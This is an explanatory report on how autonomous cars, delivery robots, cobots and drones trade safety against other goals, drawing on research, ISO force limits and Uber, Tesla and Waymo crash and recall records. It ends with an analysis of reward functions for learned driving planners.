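Developers can also put a safety filter after the network. This is a conventional program that checks each trajectory and replaces it if it breaks a rule, such as a minimum following distance. The filter's rules are as readable as those of a rule-based planner, and a log of its interventions shows how often the network's trajectories broke them. But the filter has no effect on trajectories that satisfy the rules. If it requires 1 metre of clearance from cyclists and the network has learned to leave 1.05, it never intervenes. An inspector can read the minimum gap from the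 filter's settings, but has to measure the car's driving to find out how much room cyclists usually get.

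## Robots on pavements, in buildings and in the air

Delivery robots, factory arms and drones choose their movements much as self-driving cars do. The harm they cause is often milder than a road injury, but somebody still has to decide who bears it.

### Personal space as a cost

A small delivery robot at walking pace rarely injures anyone, so planners for robots among pedestrians often add a cost for making people uncomfortable. These planners use ideas from proxemics, the study of how much space people like to keep around them. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided this space into rings. According to *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021), some planners represent personal space as a repulsive force around each pedestrian, some as a hard boundary and others as a weighted term in the cost function.

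A hard boundary can bring back the freezing problem. If it lies 1.2 metres from each person, the robot can't pass anyone standing in the middle of a two-metre corridor. With a weighted term it can pass, provided it saves enough time. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2023) describes planners that use a bell curve for this, which in its simplest form is:

C = w · exp(−d² / (2σ²))

Here d is the distance to the person and σ sets how far the discomfort extends. Suppose the weight w is 10, each second of delay costs 1, and the robot can either pass at 0.6 metres or take 4 seconds longer and pass at 1.2 metres. With σ at 0.5 metres, the close pass costs 4.9 and the detour 4.6, so the robot takes the detour. A designer might raise σ to 1.2 metres for someone who needs more space. The close pass then costs 8.8 and the detour 10.1, so the robot passes her at 0.6 metres. The wider curve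 raises the discomfort of both paths but shrinks the difference in discomfort between them. To give her more room, the designer would have to raise w as well.

The shape of the zone also matters. The planner in *Efficient and Robust Pedestrian Detection using Deep Learning for Human-Aware Navigation* (2016) gives a walking person more space in front than behind, to keep the robot from cutting in front of her. A standing person gets a circle, because the robot might otherwise pass too close behind her, and a seated person has a separate cost function. A moving wheelchair user is also seated, so none of the three cases quite fits her.

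A standard distance can also leave a wheelchair user with less space than a standing adult. Suppose the robot has to stay 0.8 metres from the centre of each person. A standing adult whose body extends 0.25 metres from the centre gets a gap of 0.55 metres. If a wheelchair user's footrests extend 0.6 metres from the centre, the gap in front of her feet is 0.2 metres. For a small child, the gap may be wide enough but the robot more frightening, since a machine one metre tall is about the height of a four-year-old.

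Hall compiled his distances mainly from middle-class adults in the north-eastern United States, and did not offer them as a universal standard. Some designers therefore adjust the distance to the person. One planner in the 2023 survey takes account of gender and whether the person is a stranger. *The Emotionally Intelligent Robot* (2019) assigns a comfort distance to each emotion its software detects in a pedestrian, and *Social Robot Navigation with Adaptive Proxemics Based on Emotions* (2024) also varies the distance with mood. Adjusting for emotion helps people whose emotions the software identifies correctly. Someone who is afraid of robots but whom the software classifies as calm may get less room than under a fixed rule.

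*From Learning to Relearning* (2021) found that researchers had yet to study fairness measures for this kind of navigation. It suggests accepting a difference in treatment only if there is a fair reason, which would allow a robot to drive more slowly around older people but not to treat people differently by race. Gender and culture are harder cases, because a group average may be wrong for the person on the pavement. A sensible compromise would be to let such estimates increase the distance the robot keeps from people but never reduce it below a common minimum.

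*A Survey on Human-aware Robot Navigation* (2021) lists who goes first at an impasse among the less well-defined social rules. Suppose a robot meets a pedestrian on a narrow pavement, and pulling over would delay the robot by 6 seconds, while stepping aside would delay her by 1 second. A planner that minimises the total delay keeps the robot moving, which seems reasonable. But a wheelchair user might have to reverse to a dropped kerb and lose 40 seconds, in which case the robot should give way. A planner that minimises only the robot's delay keeps it moving in both cases.

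A robot is less likely to freeze if its planner predicts that people will make room. But if the planner's forecasts come from recordings of people who could easily step aside, it will predict the same of people who can't.

### How hard a robot may hit a co-worker

Collaborative robots, or cobots, work next to people without a fence, so their designers have to plan for contact. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits on force and pressure for each part of the body in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices*. Its contents page marks the annex containing the limits as "informative", which means they are guidance, not requirements. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for robot workplaces, adopted the limits unchanged, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

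Zanella and colleagues also derive the formula that converts a force limit into a speed limit. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them:

v_max = (F_max / √k) · √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

F_max is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_R and m_H are the masses of the robot and the body part involved in the impact. With a limit of 100 newtons, a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre, a robot mass of 10 kg and a forearm mass of 2 kg, the robot may move at up to 0.39 metres per second. Halving the force limit halves this maximum. The limit therefore determines how much pain a worker may have to accept for faster production.

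Much of the evidence for the limits comes from the University of Mainz. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, pressed a small square probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, slowly increasing the force until the participant pressed a button at the first sign of pain. The participants were 57 men and 43 women aged 18 to 66, and 40 of the 100 worked in metal processing. The table gives the force at which pain began, in newtons, for four of the places:

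| Place | 10th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 9 | 15 | 21 | 26 |
| Shoulder joint | 11 | 24 | 34 | 41 |
| Back of the weaker hand | 26 | 44 | 56 | 69 |
| Thigh | 23 | 52 | 75 | 110 |

The Mainz team left the ISO committee to decide how to use the results. The committee set its pressure limits at the 75th percentile, a level at which three-quarters of the participants felt pain. At a 10th-percentile limit, nine in ten would have felt no pain, but judging by the forces in the table, the permitted speed would have fallen by more than half.

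A fair argument for the higher limit is that contact can cause pain without injury. Park, Han and colleagues explain in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (2019) that ISO chose pain as the criterion because it begins before injury and because there were no accurate data on mild injuries, which are hard to study ethically. Earlier work cited in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) found that an injury takes about three times as much force as slight pain. The Mainz measurements, more than 12,000 in all, did leave 16 small bruises on ten people, mostly women, but only after repeated presses.

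Men and metalworkers in Mainz had higher pain thresholds than the other participants, so a limit drawn from the whole group protects women and office workers less well. Later research has done little to correct this, as three later studies included no women. Park and colleagues measured 90 Korean men aged 20 to 50, and *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* covered 40 men. Lucas and colleagues tested 11 men to help develop a crash dummy that senses pain. Their funder had asked for men only, to exclude the influence of gender, and they acknowledge that the dummy would represent only the group they studied.

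The evidence on age is mixed. In Mainz, age made little difference. In the Korean study, men under 30 had thresholds 3 to 33% lower than older men's, but Lucas and colleagues cite research in which older people were more sensitive.

The formula also uses body masses that ISO scaled up from those of a median man. This makes the limits more cautious for smaller people, because a lighter arm recoils more easily and the formula would allow a higher speed if it used their actual masses. The assumption that the arm can recoil is more worrying. If a table pins the forearm in the example, m_H is in effect infinite and the safe speed falls from 0.39 to 0.16 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 sets lower force limits for sustained contact than for brief contact but doesn't adapt the collision model to a trapped body part.

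Some of the limits have a weaker basis than the Mainz data. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* calls most of them preliminary because they are based on unverified figures from a literature survey. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) used a 280-newton limit in tests that assumed brief contact with an arm. Since ISO/TS 15066 at least doubles the limits for contacts shorter than half a second, the limit for sustained contact is at most 140 newtons. That is above the 95th percentile for every place on the arm and hand in the Mainz study. A broad, padded surface may not hurt because it spreads the force, but a narrow tool would, so the separate pressure limit is essential.

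Even pressure limits can mislead. Multiplying a pressure limit by the contact area suggests that a robot with a larger contact surface may push harder and move faster. But Lucas and colleagues found that pain above the elbow began at an average of 64 newtons with a probe 14 millimetres wide and at only 32 newtons with one 24 millimetres wide, which had three times the area. The study had only 11 participants, so it justifies testing the assumption further but not yet abandoning it.

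ISO wrote these rules for industry. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the companion standard for the robots themselves excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. A developer of a hospital robot may still want to use the numbers. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* warns that they may suit physiotherapists but not children, elderly people or patients, and Muttray's team likewise cautioned against applying its results to sick people. Work on a new standard for contact limits, listed in DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, began in June 2025, and the committee could use it to cover a wider range of people.

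### A rescue drone that finds mostly students

A robot can also treat people unequally by bringing help to some before others. In *Fair navigation planning* (2020), Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues imagined a drone searching for disaster victims in Oxford. It leaves a base in the city centre, flies a limited distance and returns to recharge. To find as many people as possible, it uses census data to head for densely populated areas.

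Many students live in the centre. When the simulated drone thoroughly searched the area around its base, more than 50% of the people it found were aged 20 to 24, compared with about 15% of the city's population. Nobody had programmed the drone to favour students, who could probably survive longer without help than the older people further out.

Brandão and colleagues translated several principles of fairness into formulas for a route planner. The formulas use each group's share of the people found:

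| Principle | What the planner aims for |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Each group's share matches its share of the city's population |
| Rawlsian | The smallest share is as large as possible |
| Sufficientarian | Every share is above a minimum, such as 10% |
| Prioritarian | The sum of the square roots of the shares is as large as possible |
| Affirmative action | The shares match a chosen target, such as 20% younger and 80% older people |

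Because these are shares, the formulas don't account for how many people the drone finds. Suppose one route finds 550 younger and 250 older people, and another finds 120 of each. The smallest share is 31% on the first route and 50% on the second, so the Rawlsian formula ranks the second higher, although it finds fewer people in both groups. The prioritarian formula does too. This is the levelling-down problem again. The researchers describe the Rawlsian principle as maximising the chance of being found for the group least likely to be found, which would favour the first route.

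With a target of 50% men and 50% women, for example, the simulated drone found fewer men and fewer women than it did with demographic parity.

Brandão and colleagues looked for routes that offered the best compromises between finding many people and matching the city's age distribution. On these routes, 17 to 22% of the people found were aged 20 to 24. The route that found the most people, around 33,000, found slightly more than the thorough search of the centre and was also much fairer, because it took in crowded districts of both young and old residents. Matching the age distribution more closely than this route did meant finding fewer people, since older residents live further out and are more scattered, and no route matched it exactly.

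An ordinary route planner can't easily make this tradeoff because it adds up a cost for each step, whereas the value of visiting a district of pensioners depends on whom the drone has already found. When the researchers scored each small area by how closely its residents resembled the whole city and added up the scores, the routes were twice as far from parity. That method penalises a student district and a pensioner district even if visiting both would balance the result.

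Parity may also be the wrong goal for a rescue. Disaster ethics gives priority to the people most at risk, which could justify older people making up a far larger share of those found than of the population. For a hospital robot that serves patients, the researchers suggest following the priorities medical staff already use.

### Who ends up under the flight path

The Oxford drone looks for crowds, but planners for delivery drones often try to avoid them. A typical ground-risk formula for one kilometre of flight is:

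expected deaths = p · A · σ · q

Here p is the probability of a crash in that kilometre, A is the area the falling drone would hit, σ is the number of people per unit area, and q is the probability that the impact kills. *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning* (2026) uses terms of this kind and calculates the probability of death from the drone's mass and impact speed. A planner can then multiply the ground risk by a weight and add it to the distance flown.

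Suppose a drone's direct route crosses 4 kilometres of a district with 12,000 people per square kilometre, and a detour crosses 6 kilometres of suburb with 3,000. With one crash per million kilometres, an impact area of 10 square metres and a 30% chance that a person who is hit dies, the expected deaths per billion flights are 144 on the direct route and 54 on the detour. The drone takes the detour if the weight on risk is high enough.

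That choice reduces total deaths but doesn't protect the individual suburban resident, whose risk depends on how many drones fly over her, not on how many neighbours she has. If crashes are spread evenly over a strip 100 metres wide and 1,000 drones pass each day, everyone in the strip has a yearly risk of about one in 90,000, whether the strip crosses the suburb or the dense district. A planner that minimises total expected deaths sends every flight over the same suburb. Alternating between the routes would halve the highest individual risk but raise total expected deaths by about 80%.

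The result also depends on the population map. *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning* uses the average population density of each administrative unit. If all the residents of a district live in a tenth of its area and the rest is parkland, a planner using this map treats flying over the homes and over the parkland as equally dangerous.

People also move around, and *Third Party Risk Modelling and Assessment for Safe UAV Path Planning* (2021) observed that earlier risk models rarely accounted for this. In *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace*, Oh, Yoon and Kim (2022) compared two maps of an area in Seoul, one showing where people live and the other where they actually are at different times. They closed airspace wherever estimated risk exceeded an acceptable level, and the two maps led to different closures. With the map of actual locations,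 daytime closures clustered around commercial and business areas, where a census shows few residents.

The better map should prevent more deaths, but it would also tend to push daytime flights towards residential streets. The drones would then fly over people who are at home during the day, such as retired people, small children and night-shift workers trying to sleep, and a formula that counts only deaths gives their lost sleep zero weight.

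## What crashes, recalls and driving modes show about deployed vehicles

Uber, Tesla and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, don't publish the cost functions of the cars they put on the road. The nearest substitute is the official record of recalls and crashes. In the United States, a manufacturer that recalls software must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) what the defect was and how the remedy differs from the recalled version, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates some crashes in depth. Manufacturers write the recall reports, so the explanation of the cause is their own, but in several reports they identify both the goal the software prioritized and the goal it compromised.

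### One second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental software killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the human operator had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes.

Smart Cities Dive reported that the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was directly in front of the car. Even then it didn't brake. *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, in IEEE Spectrum, describes a feature called "action suppression", which Uber's engineers had added to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. It held back any planned braking for one second while alerting the operator. The operator braked only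 after the car had hit Herzberg.

The NTSB's preliminary account differed in some details, putting recognition at 1.3 seconds before impact and the impact speed at 39 mph, according to Streetsblog (2018). The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, and that the system was not designed to alert the driver at all. Both accounts give much the same reason for the missing braking, which in the preliminary report's words was "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

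A rough calculation shows how much the one-second delay affected the impact speed. Suppose the brakes need 0.3 seconds to take hold and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. At 39 mph, braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to about 20 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. After the delay, only 0.2 seconds remained, too little for the brakes to take hold.

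The delay spared the people in the car and any drivers behind it many needless hard stops, but whoever was in front of the car bore the risk. An engineer reading the cost weights would not have found this tradeoff, because it was in a timer that, for one second, had the same effect as an infinite cost on emergency braking.

Streetsblog also cites two anonymous Uber sources, who told The Information that the company had "tuned" the system to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. That would be a second tradeoff between comfort and safety, though the evidence for it is weaker than for the delay. Late recognition clearly contributed too, since a one-second delay matters much less when the software detects a pedestrian five seconds ahead. Uber halted its road tests after the crash.

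### Tesla's rolling stops and driving profiles

In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some of its cars roll through all-way stops, junctions where every driver must stop, at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla listed the conditions in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). A car could roll through only if the owner had enabled the feature in the car's profile settings, visibility was good, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, the car came to a complete stop.

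The feature saved perhaps two seconds per junction. It mainly endangered people the software failed to detect, because the car would have stopped for a pedestrian it detected. In the detector tests by Li and colleagues, the average miss rate was nearly twice as high for children as for adults. If Tesla's software had a similar weakness, the rule would have put children at greater risk than adults, even though age was not one of its conditions.

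Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then decided to disable the rolling-stop feature in all 53,822 affected cars. It knew of no collisions or injuries. The remedy turned a conditional permission into a hard constraint. The cause is not in doubt, because the recall report describes the software working as Tesla designed it. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs* also stresses that the programming was intentional.

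Tesla kept offering a choice of driving profiles. In October 2025 it added one called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry, the next most assertive profile. The profiles let the driver choose how much risk to take to save time. The driver gets all the saved time, but people in neighbouring lanes bear some of the extra risk and can't change the setting.

Official investigations don't yet show how these profiles affect safety. The same month, NHTSA began investigating about 2.88 million Teslas after cars using the company's "Full Self-Driving" system ran red lights and entered oncoming lanes, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). An assertive setting or a misread traffic light could contribute to that. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reported that a year later the agency was reviewing a petition claiming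 that cars in a fleet of roughly 1,000 were speeding in school zones. If the claim is true, the cars may have missed the signs, used a map without the school zones, or followed a speed setting that tolerates driving over the limit.

### Waymo's case against hesitation

Waymo can make its whole fleet more assertive without passengers choosing a driving profile. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told The Wall Street Journal for *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which he called necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco. A pedestrian described a stopped Waymo that began accelerating as soon as he had walked clear of it. In WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, the engineering professor William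 Riggs reports seeing one creep forward at a crossing before the pedestrian had finished crossing.

This saves the passenger and the drivers behind a few seconds. The pedestrian has less margin if she stumbles or turns back for something she dropped, and she may well be frightened. A bystander couldn't tell whether Waymo had reduced a clearance margin, raised the weight on delay or become more confident in its predictions of where pedestrians will walk, though Ludwick's statement makes a malfunction unlikely.

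Waymo has a reasonable argument for the change. Ludwick says cars become disruptive when they are too passive, and the company also argues that assertive driving makes them more predictable. Drivers who can't tell whether a car is about to go may pull around it or run into the back of it. Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber's test cars had 37 crashes in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and were the striking vehicle in only two. The count doesn't show how many of the others followed needless braking.

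A car that stops in the wrong place can cause a fatal crash. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, with driver assistance engaged, when another vehicle hit it from behind and killed the driver. A nearly identical death had occurred in Florida a few weeks earlier. These crashes are a strong argument against stopping on a freeway, but a much weaker one for edging towards somebody on a crosswalk, where traffic is slow and starting late does little harm. A company could support its case by publishing the numbers of rear-end crashes and close encounters with pedestrians before and after each such update.

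### Waymo cars and school buses

Programming cars to stay out of the way also led to Waymo's school-bus recall. Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo produced a release that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and deployed it widely in mid-September. Some cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights then calculated that they were impeding the bus and drove on.

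NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The intended benefit was a clear road for the bus, but the bus didn't need one while children were getting on or off, and those children bore the risk. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

Before the August release, the software's priorities already allowed clearing the way to take precedence over remaining stationary. The release changed the software's predictions, which triggered that ranking in a situation where it was dangerous. An inspector who compared only the planner's priorities before and after the release might have found no difference. Waymo's remedy, installed on all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, changed the priorities so that clearing the way no longer takes precedence over remaining stationary for a school bus.

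By then, media reports had prompted NHTSA to open its own investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). On 24 November, Topka emailed Waymo (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025) to ask whether it had complied with the Austin school district's request to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. The district had documented 19 incidents. Its proposal would have protected the children without any change to the planner, but it would have suspended the robotaxi service during those hours.

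The violations continued, though not always for the same reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, in which an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, a human, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. To a bystander, the incident would have looked just like the September violations.

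In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and notes that most of the reported incidents came after the remedy. A count of violations can't show whether the new priorities failed in some situations or whether the later cases had other causes, such as wrong answers from remote staff.

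NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, in which an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old. According to NHTSA, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school and had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. The car could not have predicted the path of a child it couldn't see, but it could have adjusted its speed past a row of double-parked cars at drop-off time. The choice of speed there trades travel time against the safety of children who may be hidden behind the cars.

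### Closed lanes and flooded roads

In April 2026 Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

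The company's formal explanation gives two causes joined by "and/or": wrong priorities, which are a planning problem, and failure to recognise a construction zone, which is a perception problem. It is therefore unclear which applied to which car, and how much of the behaviour was a tradeoff. To the extent that it was one, the cars reduced their exposure to other freeway hazards by driving at speed where road workers might be standing.

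The June remedy addressed both possibilities. It improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority over other hazards and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. The last change seems the most useful, because it protects workers even when the software is unsure.

It did not prevent eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The last three came just after a software update meant to keep the cars away from closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety" and citing the workers in the construction zones. Waymo recalled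 4,488 vehicles and stopped freeway trips across the country, so for now passengers have longer trips in exchange for the workers' safety. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries in these incidents.

Waymo filed another recall the same day, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. This suggests a problem with the software's perception or memory more than with the weight it gave to safety.

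The cause is easier to locate in a recall from May 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. It had detected the hazard, so the fault lay in how the software responded. Waymo doesn't explain why its cars would slow down but not stop, though one plausible reason is the danger of stopping on a fast road. Driving on would mainly put passengers at risk, since a car can go out of control in deep water. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars drive if such flooding is likely.

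### Injury crashes by type of road user

Incidents like these don't show how often a fleet hurts people. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault (Waymo, 2026).

An independent study of about 50 million miles also supports a large reduction in crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers. The study counts crashes differently from Waymo, so their percentages aren't comparable.

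Injury crashes can fall overall while rising for one group of road users. Suppose human drivers on some set of streets have 100 injury crashes, 20 of them involving cyclists, and a robotaxi fleet driving the same distance there has 40, 24 of them involving cyclists. The fleet has 60% fewer injury crashes in total but 20% more involving cyclists.

Waymo's breakdown makes it possible to check for this, because it gives the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided for each group, and the approximate crash counts can be calculated from those. For pedestrians, 87 fewer crashes is a 93% reduction, so human drivers would have had about 94 and Waymo had about 7. The intervals in the table are rough calculations from these counts. They treat the human benchmark as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger.

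| Injury crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 94 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 44 | 82% | 64–92% |
| None of these groups | 161 | 823 | 80% | 77–83% |
| All | 185 | 1,026 | 82% | 79–84% |

Per 100 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had about 3 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 35 for human drivers, and 3 with cyclists, compared with 24. Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists would make up about 20% of the human drivers' injury crashes but 13% of Waymo's. On these figures, Waymo has not made travel safer for people in vehicles by endangering those outside them.

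The differences between the three groups are much less certain, since the intervals overlap. Waymo's breakdown to March 2026 showed an 84% reduction for both cyclists and motorcyclists. Three months later the figure for motorcyclists had dropped to 82%, which corresponds to about two more crashes. Waymo says its earlier journal study covered 56.7 million miles and separated 11 types of crash. Dividing crashes this finely helps to show where the remaining danger lies, but it leaves even fewer crashes in each category.

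The breakdown doesn't separate Waymo's passengers from people in other vehicles, who would suffer much of the harm from a planner that favoured its own customers. Robotaxis also drive some of their miles empty, as in the Austin and Santa Monica incidents, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt. This probably explains part of the 80% reduction in the fourth row. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so the results may not carry over to other roads.

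Even a large reduction in pedestrian crashes doesn't show how much weight the planner gives pedestrians. Automated cars will hit fewer pedestrians whatever their cost function, because they eliminate drunk driving and phone distraction. In Geisslinger's simulations, even the selfish planner did much less harm to vulnerable road users than the planner with no risk terms. Comparing its crash record only with a worse one would make it seem to give those road users a lot of weight.

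## Testing which tradeoffs a planner makes

Crash records reflect the planner's priorities along with everything else that affects how often a car crashes. Testers can examine those priorities more directly by calculating how many crashes the planner's cost or reward function would allow. If they can't read the function, they can put the car in carefully chosen scenes and measure how it drives.

### Eight checks on a reward function

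In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks for a written reward function, most of which don't require training a planner. They applied the checks to 19 papers on learned driving and studied ten of these closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details. A function that fails any of the first four checks in the table has a flaw, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

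| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Points for a driving habit instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers |
| Order of preference | A drive that people agree is worse scores higher | 7 of 9 functions |
| Indifference point | The function accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 functions |
| Loopholes | A planner can gain points by driving badly | One mild case |
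| Missing outcomes | Something that matters has no effect on the score | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the planner drove acceptably | 8 of 8 teams |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the reward or the training setup | 9 of 10 papers |

A planner learns slowly if its only feedback comes at the end of a drive, so designers also give it points for habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. This is called reward shaping. But these habits can be wrong in some situations. One reward function deducted points for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

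For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a drive that crashes halfway to the destination with leaving the car parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but the drive that crashes scored higher under seven of the nine functions they could evaluate. In a 2019 function by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, the car earns up to 5 points for its speed every tenth of a second and loses 10 for a collision, so about two-tenths of a second of driving offsets a crash. Under this function, the drive that crashes scores about 600 and the parked car −50.

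### How many crashes a reward function accepts

The other two functions passed that check, so Knox and colleagues calculated their indifference points, the crash frequency at which a function rates driving and staying parked as equally good. Take a reward function that gives 100 points for completing a 10 km route, 0 for staying parked and −900 for crashing. If p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and staying parked are equally good when

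100 · p − 900 · (1 − p) = 0

The solution is p = 0.9, or nine completed trips for every crash. If each crash happens halfway along the route, the car drives 9.5 × 10 km = 95 km per crash. A planner that crashed every 100 km would therefore score better by driving than by staying parked.

Numbers that seem unrelated to safety can change this result. With the same rewards, the indifference point is one crash per 9.5 km on a 1 km route, compared with one per 95 km on the 10 km route. If a designer deducts 100 points for staying parked, to get the car moving, the figure for the 10 km route drops to one crash per 45 km. To match Shetty's figure for human drivers, about one crash per 800,000 km, the crash penalty would have to be about 8 million instead of 900.

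The two functions that passed the second check had indifference points of 1.02 and 0.11 km per collision. (For the first, the article gives a crash score of −516, but the 1.02 km follows from the correct score, about −2,342.) Even the more cautious function allows crashes about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. None of the nine required safer driving than that. The comparison is rough, because the human figures include only crashes reported to the police and one of the nine functions was for a racing game, but neither point comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

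Low crash penalties do have a purpose early in training, when a planner crashes constantly and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty at a level people would accept, starting training with a lower one and raising it as the planner improves. Among the designers they contacted, all eight teams that described their process had instead tuned the reward by trial and error. Their weights therefore suited one learning method in a few simulated scenes, and nobody knew what effect the same weights would have elsewhere.

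### Whether later reward functions are better

Researchers wrote these functions in 2020 or earlier, for simulators rather than cars on public roads. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) suggests little improvement since then. It found that most designers still added up their terms, often without weights, and that those who used weights usually set them by hand. The simplest safety terms penalised a gentle bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. The only method the reviewers found for validating a reward function was the set of eight checks, which they considered hard to apply by hand in complex traffic. Their review included several functions that Knox and colleagues had already examined, so it is weak evidence of what designers did afterwards.

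*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still lists rewards for heading, for smooth steering and for every moment without a collision. A newer function, from *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024), also fails the second check. The car gains 1.5 points per unit of forward progress and loses 5 for a collision. If the unit is a metre, 3.3 metres of progress offset a crash, so on any route longer than about 7 metres, crashing halfway scores better than staying parked. The NAVSIM score avoids this flaw by cancelling all progress in a scene where the car hits someone, but few people would accept its break-even risk of one in 12.

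Tools for testing cost functions have improved more than the functions themselves. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of trajectories matches a person's, which could automate part of the second check. It warns that the result may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

All these methods test the written reward. In the *NoRD* experiments, two training methods used the same reward but produced planners that drove very differently, which is a good reason to test the trained planner as well.

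### Scenes that differ in one feature

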